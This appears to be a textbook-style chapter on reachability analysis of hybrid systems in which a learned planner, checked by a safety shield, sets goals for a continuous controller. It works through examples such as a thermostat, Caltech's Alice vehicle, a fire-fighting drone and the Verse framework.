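# Reachability analysis of hybrid systems with a learned planner and a continuous controller

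## Planners, controllers and hybrid automata

Reachability analysis is a method for checking whether a machine is safe. An engineer uses a mathematical model of the machine to work out every state it could reach, then looks for dangerous ones. Alur (2011) reports in *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems* that researchers have used this and related methods on systems including aircraft collision avoidance and adaptive cruise control.

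Many robots and vehicles have two levels of control. A planner picks the next goal, such as a point on a map, and a controller drives the machine towards it. The planner makes decisions at discrete moments while the machine moves continuously, so a model of the whole needs both jumps and smooth motion. Systems that combine the two are called hybrid systems. They are hard to analyse even when both levels are hand-written, and harder when the planner is a trained neural network, because it has no written rules to inspect.

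### States, controllers and planners

The state of a system is the list of current quantities needed to predict how it will behave. A simple state for a car on flat ground consists of two numbers for position, one for heading and one for speed. The state changes according to a differential equation of the form x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change and u is the control input. For a car, the control input is the steering angle and the acceleration. Given a starting state and an input, the equation determines the trajectory, which is the curve that the state follows.

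A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state and computes the input from it. For example, a drone at a height of h metres may need to hover at g metres. A simple controller sets the climbing speed in proportion to the gap, which gives h′ = k(g − h). With k = 0.5 per second, the gap halves about every 1.4 seconds. If someone changes g from 10 to 30, the drone immediately follows a different differential equation, although its height has not yet changed.

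The planner chooses g. The controller beneath it is the low-level controller, and the machine together with its low-level controller is the agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Potok (2018) considers cases where standard engineering methods are good enough for the low-level controller and the planner is the difficult part. His example is a fire-fighting drone whose planner has to decide where to collect water and from which side to approach a fire that may spread, while avoiding obstacles. Learning is attractive here because good rules for all this are hard to write down.

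Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, by trial and error. The learner observes a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many trials, the learner adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. A table can hold a value for every state in small problems, but large problems require a neural network instead. Because expected reward is an average, a policy can score well and still crash on rare runs. The learner also encounters dangerous situations during training, which, as Potok notes, has no consequences in a video game but may be unacceptable elsewhere.

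### The hybrid automaton

The standard model for such two-level systems is the hybrid automaton. It has finitely many modes and a few continuous variables. Each mode has a flow, the differential equation that the variables obey there, and an invariant, the condition under which the system may stay in that mode. Each jump from one mode to another has a guard, the set of states in which it can happen, and a reset, which gives the values of the variables just afterwards. A set of initial states completes the definition.

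Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, illustrates it with a thermostat. The only variable is the temperature x, and there are two modes:

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Guard for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | x′ = −0.1x | x ≥ 18 | x < 19 |
| On | x′ = 5 − 0.1x | x ≤ 22 | x > 21 |

The heater starts in Off at 20 degrees and the room cools. After about 0.51 units of time the temperature drops below 19, and from then on the heater may come on. It must come on by the time the temperature reaches 18 degrees, after about 1.05 units, because the invariant doesn't allow the system to stay in Off any longer. In On the temperature climbs towards 50 degrees, but the heater may go off above 21 and must go off at 22. The jumps don't change the temperature, so the reset is trivial. Johansson's *Hybrid Control Systems* gives a bouncing ball as an example of a nontrivial reset. At each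 bounce the velocity v becomes −cv, with c below 1, because the ball reverses direction and loses some energy.

Because this thermostat may switch before it must, it has infinitely many possible runs from a single starting state, one for every choice of switching times. Johansson describes a stricter thermostat that switches at exactly 18 and 20 degrees, so each starting state has only one run. The looser model is useful when the designer does not know exactly when a sensor will respond. All its runs keep the temperature between 18 and 22 degrees, but this depends on the assumption that the heater responds to every command. The model leaves out the possibility of a stuck relay, so analyzing it cannot reveal that failure.

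In a hybrid automaton for a robot, each goal the planner can set is a mode, and the low-level controller determines the flow. Jumps occur when the surroundings change, the robot reaches its goal, or the planner has to propose a new one.

The hybrid automaton came out of computer science in the early 1990s. At a workshop in the Dutch town of Mook in June 1991, researchers compared ways of reasoning about programs with deadlines and argued about how to add continuous motion to them, as Alur recalls in *Hybrid Systems*, a lecture on the field's early years. One challenge problem from the time was to determine whether a cat catches a mouse when the two set off at different moments and speeds. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues introduced the model in *Hybrid Automata*, published in the proceedings of a second workshop, held in Lyngby, Denmark, in October 1992. It generalised the timed automaton,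 whose only continuous variables are clocks. The paper also showed that no algorithm can settle every question about which states a hybrid automaton reaches, even for very restricted classes of automata.

### Why the two levels belong in one model

One way to analyse the levels is separately, by establishing that the controller follows whatever it receives and then planning as though it followed perfectly. Johansson describes how this works in a factory, where designers reduce each machine to a fixed service time and plan the production line around those times. The plan is valid as long as every machine keeps to its time, but the caution leaves buffers too large and machines idle. A more serious problem occurs when the planner issues a command the controller cannot carry out, as happened with a vehicle called Alice.

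Alice was the California Institute of Technology's entry for the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles in traffic. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held it on 3 November 2007 and invited 35 of 89 applicant teams to a qualifying event beforehand. *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, by Burdick, duToit and colleagues, reports that Alice passed two of the three tests there but failed to qualify because it merged poorly. The failed test involved left turns into moving traffic. Alice got stuck in the middle of an intersection at the corner of a sharp turn, stuttering forwards and braking, and almost had a collision.

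Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2012), trace the stuttering to three parts of the vehicle, Alice. A path planner produced waypoints and reacted rather slowly. A faster obstacle-avoidance system braked hard whenever Alice came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from the planned path. To protect the steering gear, the low-level controller limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed. When Alice pulled away slowly on a path with a sharp left turn, this limit kept it from turning tightly enough, so it left the path. The avoidance system braked in response, and the cycle repeated because Alice was again moving too slowly to make the turn.

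Braking when Alice was missing a turn made it miss by more, because its steering was more tightly limited at lower speeds. Let e₁ be the vehicle's sideways distance from the current segment of the path and e₂ the angle between its heading and that segment. The controller computes a steering angle of −k₁e₁ − k₂e₂, where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants, to turn the vehicle back towards the line, but it caps the size of the angle at δ times the speed. (The real limit was on the rate of steering; capping the angle is a conservative simplification.) With a wheelbase of 3 metres and δ = 0.1, two of the values that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use in their plots, the tightest possible turn at 4 metres per second has a radius of about 7 metres. At 1 metre per second the radius is about 30 metres, far too wide for a street corner.

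### What the proof about Alice covers

After the event, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues modelled the vehicle and its controller as a hybrid automaton and proved that, under certain conditions, the deviation e₁ never exceeds a fixed bound. If the planner also keeps its paths at least that far from all obstacles, the vehicle does not hit any of them.

The argument uses a region of the state space with limits on the deviation, the steering angle that the controller requests, and the speed, which can be neither too high nor too low. The controller recomputes its commands every Δ seconds. For each side of the region's boundary, either the vehicle's state at the latest recomputation was too far away for the vehicle to reach that side within Δ seconds, or the command computed from that state makes the motion at that side point inwards. In both cases the vehicle is still inside the region at the next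 recomputation, so it never leaves. This step requires checking only directions, distances and speeds, without solving the differential equations.

That covers a single straight segment. At a corner, the line that the vehicle should follow changes abruptly, and e₁ and e₂ jump with it, possibly out of the region. The proof therefore also relies on the vehicle's deviation and heading error shrinking into smaller and smaller regions along each segment, so a longer segment leaves room for a sharper corner at its end. In the paper's plotted examples, with segments of up to 20 metres, a single corner may bend by no more than roughly 14 degrees, so the planner has to build a left turn from several shallow bends.

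The theorem holds under conditions on the path and the brake. Each corner must be gentle enough for the length of the segment before it. A new path must start at the vehicle's position, point roughly the way the vehicle is heading, and arrive when the vehicle is not going too fast. The brake must not come on when the vehicle is already slow, and it must release before the speed falls below a set minimum. Parameters that permit sharper corners permit braking only at higher speeds, but the team had not worked this out before the competition and had allowed both sharp corners and braking at low speed. In simulation, the vehicle made its sharp left turn when the path met the conditions and stuttered again when the path violated them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues conclude that the software design was sound and blame an "unfortunate choice" of parameters.

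That verdict is a little too favorable to the design, since no single component contained the mistake and no component's own specification would have exposed it. The theorem also treats paths as external inputs instead of modeling the planner, and its proof holds for paths that meet the conditions. Programmers can build those conditions into a conventional planner, but training a neural network for reward gives no comparable assurance that its paths will meet them.

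### Testing and the safety question

The Caltech team had run thousands of hours of simulations and driven more than 300 miles before the qualifying event without seeing the fault, which required a sharp turn, low speed and braking at the wrong moment to coincide. More testing might have found the fault but could not have proved its absence because, as Alur points out, a single simulation covers one choice of inputs, and a system with continuous variables has infinitely many.

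Suppose that a temperature below 18.001 degrees does damage, and that somebody simulates a thousand runs of the thermostat in which the heater comes on once, at a temperature drawn at random between 18 and 19. Each run has one chance in a thousand of exposing the problem, so the probability that all thousand miss it is about 37 per cent. Reasoning about the whole set of runs is certain to find it, because the heater may wait until 18 degrees, which makes 18 degrees reachable and the thermostat unsafe. If the damage began only below 17 degrees, the same reasoning would prove the thermostat safe, which even a million simulations without damage could not do. Potok quotes an old remark that program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence".

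One advantage of testing over proof is that it uses the real car, with worn tyres and noisy sensors. The equations for Alice leave out skidding and give the controller the car's exact position. A proof about this model applies to the car only as far as the model is accurate.

The safety question is whether any allowed run of a model can enter the unsafe set, the set of states that must never occur. The allowed runs cover every permitted starting state, every switching time that the guards and invariants allow, every change in the surroundings that the model includes, and every goal that the planner might set. A simulation may happen to find a run that enters the unsafe set, which is enough to show that the model is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires accounting for every allowed run, including those that begin with a goal nobody expected the network to choose.

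## The automaton with planner, environment and re-planning transitions

Potok models the planner, the agent and the environment as a single hybrid automaton in which the planner keeps learning during execution. Each state of the automaton consists of the agent's state, the environment's state, the current goal and the current planner. The symbol ⊥ replaces the goal when no goal is set.

His example is the fire-fighting drone. The drone's state consists of nine real numbers, three each for position, velocity and orientation, and a marker for whether the water tank is full or empty. The environment is a map of square cells, sixteen of them in his test layouts. Each cell is burning at an intensity from 1 to 4, unlit, extinguished, an obstacle, or a source of water. Every cell is also a possible goal. The environment state is discrete because it represents the output of the drone's sensing software,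 which changes only when the software updates it.

Seven functions determine how the parts affect one another:

| Function | Input | Output | For the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation map, Obs | agent state | observed agent state | the drone's cell, and whether the tank is full |
| Environment update, En | environment state | set of possible next environment states | the fire spreads |
| Guard, Grd | goal | agent states that count as having reached it | a box around the centre of the cell |
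| Joint update, AE | agent state, environment state, goal | new agent and environment states | the tank fills, or water falls on a fire |
| Planner | observed agent state, environment state, current goal | next goal | a neural network picks a cell |
| Learner, Le | planner, observed agent state, environment state, goal or ⊥ | new planner | reinforcement learning adjusts the network |
| Shield, Sh | observed agent state, environment state, proposed goal | "safe" or "unsafe" | a filter for cells the drone should not fly to |

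The observation map discards the drone's speed and its position within a cell. A drone hovering in the middle of a cell and one crossing its corner at full speed give the planner and the shield the same input, so a verdict of "safe" has to hold for both. The planner does receive the complete map of the fire, without errors.

The shield checks one proposed goal at a time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shields into reinforcement learning, and its shield can instead list all the safe actions before each decision. With sixteen goals, sixteen calls to Potok's function produce the same kind of list, so the two approaches differ mainly in convenience and computing time.

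### The planner as part of the state

While the planner is learning, the system's future behavior depends on the current planner, so the state should include the planner. A drone over the water source with a full tank may fly toward the fire or toward the wrong corner of the map, depending on its network's current weights, which change again at the next decision.

This makes the state very large. In Potok's implementation, the network that picks goals has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and, on a four-by-four map, eight outputs. It has more than 41,000 weights even without the first layer, compared with nine numbers for the drone's motion.

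To check safety alone, a smaller model would be enough, one without the planner in which the automaton can jump to any goal that the shield approves. This covers everything that any planner could get past the shield. Potok relies on this when he analyses a goal, because the states that the drone passes through on its way to a given cell don't depend on the network that chose the cell. He needs the planner in the state for his other requirement, the mission, because whether the system achieves it depends on what the planner learns. The mission is a set of target states for the environment, such as those with no fire, and the system achieves it if every run eventually enters this set and stays there.

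### The three transitions

Between jumps, only the agent's part of the state changes. There are three kinds of jump:

| Transition | Enabled when | Changes | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | time τ has passed since the last one | environment | agent, goal, planner |
| Planner | a goal is set and the agent is in its guard | agent, environment, planner, goal | none of the four parts |
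| Re-plan | no goal is set | planner, goal | agent, environment |

One of Potok's layouts shows how the planner, environment and re-planning transitions work together. The drone starts in the top left corner of the map, with an empty tank in this example. There is water in the top right corner and a fire of intensity 4 in the bottom left, and an obstacle blocks the straight line between the water and the fire. The fire spreads to the right along the bottom row.

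The environment transition spreads the fire. Each burning or unlit cell takes a new value, which is a weighted sum of the fire intensities in and around it, with weights that represent the wind. For example, if the weights are 1 for the cell itself and 1 for its left-hand neighbour, an unlit cell to the right of a fire of intensity 1 starts to burn at intensity 1. The sum needs to be clipped, because a cell burning at 4 whose left-hand neighbour also burns at 4 would otherwise get the value 8, which is Potok's code for a water source. The wind is not available to the learner or the shield, so an update function that covers every possible wind has to return a set of next maps, one for each wind.

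Whatever the fire does, a drone in flight carries on to the same cell. Suppose that this cell is the water source. When the drone enters the guard, a planner transition takes place, and it does four things in a single instant:

1. The joint update changes the agent and the environment. Here it fills the tank.
2. The learner adjusts the planner, using the goal just reached and the observation from before the tank was full.
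3. The adjusted planner proposes a new goal, using the observation from after the tank was full.
4. The shield checks the proposal. If the verdict is "safe", the proposal becomes the goal. Otherwise the goal becomes ⊥.

If the planner proposes the burning cell, the shield rejects the proposal because the direct route leads through the obstacle. The goal is then unset (⊥), which enables a re-plan transition. The learner adjusts the planner again, with a very large penalty for the rejected choice, and the new planner makes another proposal. No time passes during this transition, so the drone does not move and the fire does not spread. If the planner now proposes the top left corner, the shield can approve it and the drone flies there. Its arrival does not change the tank or the map, but the planner can now propose the burning cell, which the drone can reach by flying straight down the left-hand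 column. If the shield had rejected the corner too, the goal would have remained ⊥ and enabled another re-plan transition. The definition does not limit the number of consecutive re-plan transitions.

When the drone reaches the fire with a full tank, the joint update empties the tank and lowers the fire's intensity by one. A fire of intensity 1 goes out and cannot burn again. Putting out a fire of intensity 4 therefore takes four loads of water, even if it does not spread.

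Planning researchers often classify transitions differently. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, separates events, which happen automatically in the environment once their conditions hold, from actions, which the agent decides on. Under this distinction, the spread of the fire is an event, and a re-plan transition is purely a decision. A planner transition combines the two, because the drone's arrival causes the water to fall on the fire and the next cell is chosen in the same jump. As a result, nothing can happen between the effect of one goal and the choice of the next. In a real drone, however, the network needs some milliseconds to produce its answer, and the map can change during that time.

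Potok's definition gives the planner's third input as a goal, but a re-plan transition supplies ⊥ there. This is harmless for the drone, whose planner ignores that input. He also says the joint update may be nondeterministic, but his formula returns exactly one result. Modeling a pump that sometimes fails to fill the tank would require a set-valued update, like the one for the environment.

### Transitions that cannot wait

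All three transitions are urgent, meaning each occurs as soon as it is enabled. Henzinger's thermostat allows a delay, whereas an urgent version would switch its heater off at exactly 21 degrees.

In *From Simulation Models to Hybrid Automata Using Urgency and Relaxation* (2016), Minopoli and Frehse give each mode an urgency condition, under which time cannot pass. When two automata run in parallel, time stops as soon as either one's condition holds. Potok's model needs something like this because he gives no differential equation for when no goal is set. If time could pass then, the model would not determine how the drone moves.

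An invariant can fail to force a jump, though it seems a simpler way to do so. The invariant and the guard usually share a border, and Minopoli and Frehse point out that a system whose variables stop changing on that border can stay there forever. A drone that came to rest exactly on the edge of its guard would be an example.

Leaving urgency out can produce false alarms. In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) describe a model of cars on a three-lane road in which a car that closes in on a slower one is supposed to change lane. Their version for the analysis tool JuliaReach omitted the condition that makes the change urgent, so it included runs in which the car stayed in its lane and hit the one ahead. JuliaReach correctly reported a collision in this version, although the intended design is safe.

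Urgency can also make a model too optimistic, because no digital controller reacts at the instant a condition becomes true. Minopoli and Frehse illustrate this with a power converter that has to switch when a voltage equals exactly 15. Their simulation advances in small time steps and misses all three times the voltage crosses this value. The corresponding automaton with an urgent transition never misses a crossing, so a proof that the automaton is safe would not apply to the simulation or to a chip that samples the voltage in the same way. Minopoli and Frehse therefore relax the model by letting the controller check its guards only at intervals of up to Δ and with a measurement error of up to ε. The analysis has to cover all the resulting behaviour. If the relaxed model is safe, it is also safe with any shorter interval.

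This problem affects the drone less than the converter, because the drone's guard is a box instead of a single value. Potok also assumes that the low-level controller is goal-tracking, meaning it brings the agent into the guard of the current goal and keeps it there, so a late check still finds the drone inside. The delay still changes where the jump happens. At 10 metres per second, a drone that checks its position every 0.1 seconds may be up to a metre inside the box when it releases its water, while the urgent model has it at the edge. The next flight then starts from a different point, which an analysis that starts only from the edge would not cover.

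### A timer that runs out on arrival

Potok describes the three kinds of transition as mutually exclusive, but this holds only between planner and re-plan transitions, because one requires a goal and the other requires that there be none. An environment transition can be enabled at the same time as either, because it depends only on a timer, which can run out just as the drone reaches its goal or while the planner is searching for a new one.

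The overlap is hard to see because the definition leaves the timer out of the state, as a footnote in the thesis acknowledges. Without the timer, the state does not determine whether an environment transition is enabled. Adding a clock that counts up from zero, enables the environment transition at τ and then resets to zero fixes this and makes the overlap visible. *Formal composition of hybrid systems* (2019) sets a strict standard for determinism. In every mode, the guards of different jumps must be disjoint from one another and from the region where the system flows, and the flow from each state must be unique. Potok's automaton does not meet the condition on guards, so it is not deterministic by this standard.

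When both transitions are enabled, both occur, because neither disables the other. The order makes a difference, though. Take a fire of intensity 1 with an unlit cell to its right, the wind from the earlier example, and a drone that arrives with a full tank just as the timer runs out:

- If the planner transition comes first, the drone puts out the fire. The environment update finds nothing burning, and the neighbouring cell stays unlit.
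- If the environment transition comes first, the fire spreads to the neighbouring cell. The drone then puts out the original fire, and the new one burns on.

If this was the only fire on the map, only one of the two orders completes the mission. The goals may also differ, because the planner and the shield use the map as it is when the planner transition occurs.

Both orders of arrival and map update can be reachable even without an exact tie, because in reachability analysis the drone usually starts from a whole set of states. If it takes between 9.5 and 10.5 seconds to arrive, depending on where in its cell it starts, and the map updates after 10 seconds, then some starting points lead to an arrival before the update and others to an arrival after it. An analysis that assumed a fixed order for all of these runs would miss one of the two outcomes.

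Simulation programmers have met the same difficulty. *Unbiased Deterministic Total Ordering of Parallel Simulations with Simultaneous Events* (2021) attaches tie-breaking values to events so that a simulation gives the same result every time. This helps with debugging, but *Hybrid Simulation Safety* (2017) warns that an arbitrary choice of order gives "accidental determinism", which is unsafe if the order matters. It proposes that a simulator enter a "limbo" state whenever two events fall close together. The simulation then continues if the modeller has specified how to handle the case, and otherwise stops with an error.

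A safety proof can handle ties by covering the results of both orders. Fixing one order is valid only if the drone's software enforces that order, for instance by always processing a waiting map update before calling the planner.

### An obstacle that moves during a flight

The obstacles in Potok's experiments stand still. The environment update could also describe moving obstacles, as he notes, and he lists them as future work, but the automaton gives the drone no way to react to them. If an environment transition moves an obstacle into the drone's path halfway through a flight the shield has approved, it does not change the goal. A planner transition can occur only once the drone has arrived, and a re-plan transition only when no goal is set, so the drone keeps flying towards the obstacle.

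Safety depends entirely on the check before take-off, which has to allow for every map that could arise during the flight. Suppose that an obstacle can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right at each update. In Potok's layout, the obstacle starts in the second row and third column, so it could be in any of 5 cells after one update and any of 11 after two. On a map of sixteen cells, a shield that allows for this would have to reject most flights longer than a couple of updates.

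The shield receives the observed state and the proposed goal, but not the time until the next map update. If the map updates every 10 seconds and a flight takes 15, one or two updates may occur during the flight, depending on how soon the first comes. A check that started the update timer from zero at take-off would count only one, so it would clear some flights during which the obstacle can move twice.

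A designer could instead add a fourth kind of transition that repeats the check after every map update and sets the goal to ⊥ if the flight is no longer safe. That would make the drone more responsive, but the shield would have to check goals for a drone that is already moving, and there may be no safe goal left. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If an obstacle can appear 8 metres ahead, cancelling the goal comes too late, and only a check before the flight could have prevented the collision.

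### Scenarios in Verse

Li and colleagues describe Verse, a software framework in which agents normally make decisions while moving. Users write a scenario in Python, and the framework translates it into a hybrid automaton. A scenario consists of a map and several agents, each with a sensor and its own decision logic. Moving obstacles are also agents. An agent may change its mode whenever the conditions in its code hold, without having to reach a goal first.

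The running example is a road with two parallel lanes, 4 metres apart. A car has three internal modes: cruising, switching left and switching right. Its decision logic is a short piece of code. A cruising car switches left if another car in the same lane is between 6 and 8 metres ahead, and goes back to cruising once it has moved at least 2.5 metres across.

The map describes the road and the code does not, so the same code can drive a car on roads of different shapes. The map takes the car's current track and the mode change the code has chosen, and returns the new track. For example, if a car is cruising in the right-hand lane and the code chooses a switch to the left, the map returns a path from the car's position into the left-hand lane. For a switch to the right, it returns nothing because there is no lane there, so the automaton contains no such transition.

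The sensor takes the state of the whole scenario and returns a set of possible observations. A transition is enabled if at least one of these observations satisfies its condition. With an exact sensor, for example, the car can switch left at gaps between 6 and 8 metres. If the sensor has an error of up to half a metre, it returns every value from 7.8 to 8.8 for a true gap of 8.3 metres, and the car may switch left because the reading could be 7.8. The noisy sensor therefore makes the switch possible at gaps between 5.5 and 8.5 metres. Potok's model uses exact observations, so it does not cover a wrongly placed obstacle on the drone's map. Li and colleagues concede that bounded sensor errors do not fully capture the mistakes of learned perception systems, which depend on the state and on conditions such as lighting.

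Before translating a scenario, the framework checks that the decision logic reads only variables that the sensor supplies. For example, it rejects code that uses another car's speed if the sensor gives only distances. It also checks that the map permits the agent's mode changes.

Verse has no counterpart to the learner. Its decision logic is fixed code, so the state doesn't need to include it, and the neural network in the examples is a low-level controller that flies a drone. Verse also has no shield; the analysis examines the whole finished design before anyone runs it, rather than filtering decisions one at a time.

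The paper's main theorem, Theorem 4.1, is that if a scenario passes both checks, its runs correspond exactly to the executions of the translated automaton, and a safety property holds for one precisely when it holds for the other. The proof combines the states of all the agents into one state of the automaton, shows that every step on either side matches a step on the other, and extends this to whole runs by induction. The result isn't deep, since the definition of a run lists nearly the same conditions as the definition of the automaton, but it is useful because a translation that lost a single transition could turn an unsafe scenario into a safe automaton. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the translation software.

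The formal definitions are also narrower than the surrounding description. In the runs that the theorem covers, every step lasts the same time δ (except that the last may be shorter in the automaton's executions), and exactly one agent changes mode between consecutive steps. Read literally, this excludes two cars changing lanes at the same instant, which the text elsewhere allows. The proof also gives every mode the invariant "true", which never forces a transition, whereas the comparison with JuliaReach treats urgency as part of Verse's semantics. Both gaps look repairable, but they remain in the theorem as stated.

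### When two agents move at once

If several agents can change mode at the same instant, the automaton moves them one after another, in every possible order, with no time in between. When an agent changes mode, it may also reset some of its continuous variables, such as its speed. By Proposition 4.2, if no agent observes a variable that another agent resets, then for any two agents that can move at the same instant, the system reaches the same state whether they move in either order or simultaneously. This is because the first move changes nothing the second agent observes, so the second agent does what it would have done anyway.

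This argument is incomplete because the condition covers only continuous variables. The agent that moves first also changes its mode, which other agents may observe. In the two-lane example they do, since each car compares its own track with the other car's.

The fire-fighting drone shows how this can go wrong. In Verse a transition can change only the agent that makes it, so the drone cannot lower the fire directly, and a modeller would make the fire an agent of its own. The drone empties its tank if it is over a fire with a full tank, and a fire of intensity 1 goes out if there is a drone with a full tank above it. Neither move resets a continuous variable, so the condition of the proposition holds. Yet the results differ:

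| Order | Fire | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Drone first | still burning | empty |
| Fire first | out | full |
| Both at once | out | empty |

If the drone updates first, its tank is already empty when the fire's condition is checked, and the water has no effect. If the fire updates first, the drone no longer has a fire to empty its tank on. Potok's joint update avoids this problem by changing the tank and the fire together. The proposition becomes correct if its condition also covers modes, so that no agent observes another agent's mode or reset variables. Li and colleagues report that their condition holds in all their experiments, but the stronger condition would need a separate check.

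They add that the analysis stays sound even where the order matters, because it explores both orders and so reaches more states than a simultaneous move would. The table is a counterexample, since neither order leads to the result of the simultaneous move. The analysis can therefore miss a dangerous state. Suppose two cars drive side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, and each moves into the middle lane if no other car is in it or heading for it. In either order, the first car to move blocks the other, so the analysis finds no collision. But two real cars could read their sensors at the same moment, both find the middle lane free, and both move into it.

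A modeller can bring this collision back into the model by splitting each decision into two transitions, one that stores the sensor reading and a later one that acts on it. Both cars can then store "free" before either moves. Where agents react to each other's modes, the model needs this separation to show the danger, although Li and colleagues write that the modeller "need not separate observation from action".

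## Executions and bounded-time reachable sets

The safety question covers every allowed run of the automaton, so the analysis needs an exact definition of a run. Potok builds runs from trajectories. A trajectory gives the state at each moment from time 0 to some finite end time, with no jumps. The end time may be 0, in which case the trajectory is a single state.

An execution is an alternating sequence of trajectories and jumps that starts in an initial state. Every jump must be one that the automaton allows, and it leads from the last state of one trajectory to the first state of the next. The fire-fighting drone could have this execution:

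1. The drone flies towards the water source for 10 seconds.
2. An environment transition spreads the fire.
3. The drone flies on for 2 seconds and reaches the water.
4. A planner transition fills the tank. The shield rejects the next proposal, so no goal is set.
5. A trajectory of zero seconds follows.
6. A re-plan transition sets a goal that the shield approves.
7. The drone flies towards this goal for 3 seconds.

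The duration of an execution is the total duration of its trajectories, here 15 seconds. Its last state is the last state of its last trajectory. Here, that state includes the drone 3 seconds into the second flight, along with the map, the goal and the planner at that moment.

At 12 seconds this execution passes through three states, one on arrival, one after the planner transition and one after the re-plan transition. Potok defines the state at time 12 as the last of them. This convention can hide a violation of a safety requirement. Suppose a cell must never burn, and a drone with a full tank arrives there exactly when the fire spreads into it. If the environment transition comes first, the cell catches fire and the water puts it out in the same instant, so the state at that time, by Potok's definition, has no fire in the cell.

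### The reachable set

A state is reachable from a set Q₀ within time T if some run that starts in Q₀ and lasts at most T ends in that state. Reach(Q₀, T) is the set of all such states. It includes every state that these runs pass through, however briefly, because a run cut short is also a run. If Q₀ is the set of initial states, the system is safe up to time T when Reach(Q₀, T) contains no unsafe state.

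In a small example, a point moves in the plane according to x′ = g − x in each coordinate, where g is the goal. Distances are in metres and times in seconds. The solution is x(t) = g + (x(0) − g)e⁻ᵗ. The offset from the goal shrinks by the same factor in both coordinates, so the point travels in a straight line and slows down as it gets closer. The point may start anywhere in the box from −0.2 to 0.2 in each coordinate. An obstacle covers the rectangle from 1.8 to 2.2 horizontally and from 0.3 to 0.8 vertically.

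We say the point has arrived once it is within 0.05 of the goal in each coordinate. For the goals (4, 0) and (4, 2), no start is more than 4.2 from the goal in either coordinate, and 4.2/0.05 = 84, so the point arrives from every start within ln 84 ≈ 4.43 seconds.

The goal (4, 0) is safe. The point's height never exceeds the 0.2 at which it may start, and the obstacle begins at 0.3.

For the goal (4, 2), the run from the centre of the box climbs half a metre for every metre forwards. It passes over the obstacle at heights between 0.9 and 1.1, so a single simulation from the centre would not reveal a collision. But the goal is unsafe, because a run that starts at (0.2, −0.2) cuts across the top left corner of the obstacle. It enters at about 0.55 seconds, is at (1.91, 0.79) after 0.6 seconds, and leaves at about 0.61.

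A safety check needs the set of states reachable within time T, which is much larger than the set reachable at exactly T. After 1 second on the way to (4, 2), all the runs are in a box about 0.15 wide around (2.53, 1.26), well past the obstacle, but some of them have gone through it. Checking at several times may not help either. All the collisions in this example happen between 0.54 and 0.61 seconds, so a check every quarter of a second would miss them all.

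### Why the timer belongs in the state

Now suppose that an environment transition occurs every second and can lower the obstacle's bottom edge by any amount up to 0.2, from 0.3 to as little as 0.1, while the top edge stays fixed. Is (4, 0) still a safe goal?

The point can reach the obstacle's left side after 0.55 seconds at the earliest. A later transition can still be dangerous, because the obstacle can come down on a point that is already beneath it. A point that starts at (0, 0.2) is at (2, 0.1) after ln 2, or about 0.69 seconds, and touches the obstacle if the edge drops to 0.1 at any time up to then. After 0.69 seconds every run is below 0.1, and by 0.85 seconds every run has passed the obstacle, so a second drop comes too late to cause contact.

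Whether the goal is safe depends on how long ago the last transition occurred. If it occurred 0.2 seconds before the start, the next one comes after 0.8 seconds and the goal is safe. If it occurred 0.5 seconds before the start, the next one comes after 0.5 seconds and the goal is unsafe. The point, the obstacle and the goal are the same in both cases, so without a timer in the state, the two cases count as one state, and no function of that state can classify both correctly. If the designer doesn't know the timer's reading, the set of initial states has to include every reading from 0 to 1 second, and then the goal is unsafe.

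The example also shows why the analysis has to keep each agent state paired with its own environment state. When the timer starts at 0.2 seconds, the agent reaches heights above 0.1 beneath the obstacle in some runs, and the obstacle's edge comes down to 0.1 in some runs, but never at the same time. Potok's safety condition uses both the agent and environment parts of the reachable set. Computing these parts separately and then pairing every agent state with every environment state would show a collision that cannot happen.

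### Working backwards from danger

An analysis can also start from the unsafe set and collect every state from which some run enters it. The system is unsafe if this backward set contains an initial state. For a fixed goal, the forward and backward calculations give the same answer about safety, but the backward one also identifies the initial states from which a run can enter the unsafe set. For the goal (4, 2), these states form a triangle in the bottom right corner of the starting box, with vertices at about (−0.03, −0.2), (0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.07), covering about 9 per cent of the box.

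A different backward set is useful when there is still a choice of control. It contains the states from which the system enters the unsafe set whatever the controller does:

| Set | What it contains | Is (0.2, −0.2) in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable set | states that some run from the starting box reaches | yes, as a start |
| Backward set for the goal (4, 2) | states from which the flight to (4, 2) hits the obstacle | yes |
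| Backward set with a free choice of goal | states from which every choice leads into the obstacle | no, because (4, 0) is safe |

With the original obstacle, the state (1.75, 0.5) is in the last of these sets. It is 5 centimetres from the obstacle, and under either goal the point moves forwards at more than 2 metres per second and does not move up or down quickly enough to avoid a collision.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes this kind of set by treating control as a game against disturbances such as wind. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (Borquez, Peng et al., 2023) extends it to systems that can choose some of their jumps and have to make others. The same mathematics also applies to reaching a desirable target, as in the paper's example of a robot dog that can walk or crawl under a table. The set in that example consists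 of the combinations of position and gait from which the dog can reach a marked area within 5 seconds.

Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, turn reachable sets into a safety filter. For each state and mode, they compute the smallest clearance from the unsafe set that the best control can guarantee against the worst disturbance. If this clearance is negative, failure is unavoidable. The algorithm works backwards in small time steps from the end of the period. At each step it updates the clearance for continuous motion, compares it with the clearance after each available jump, and keeps the largest.

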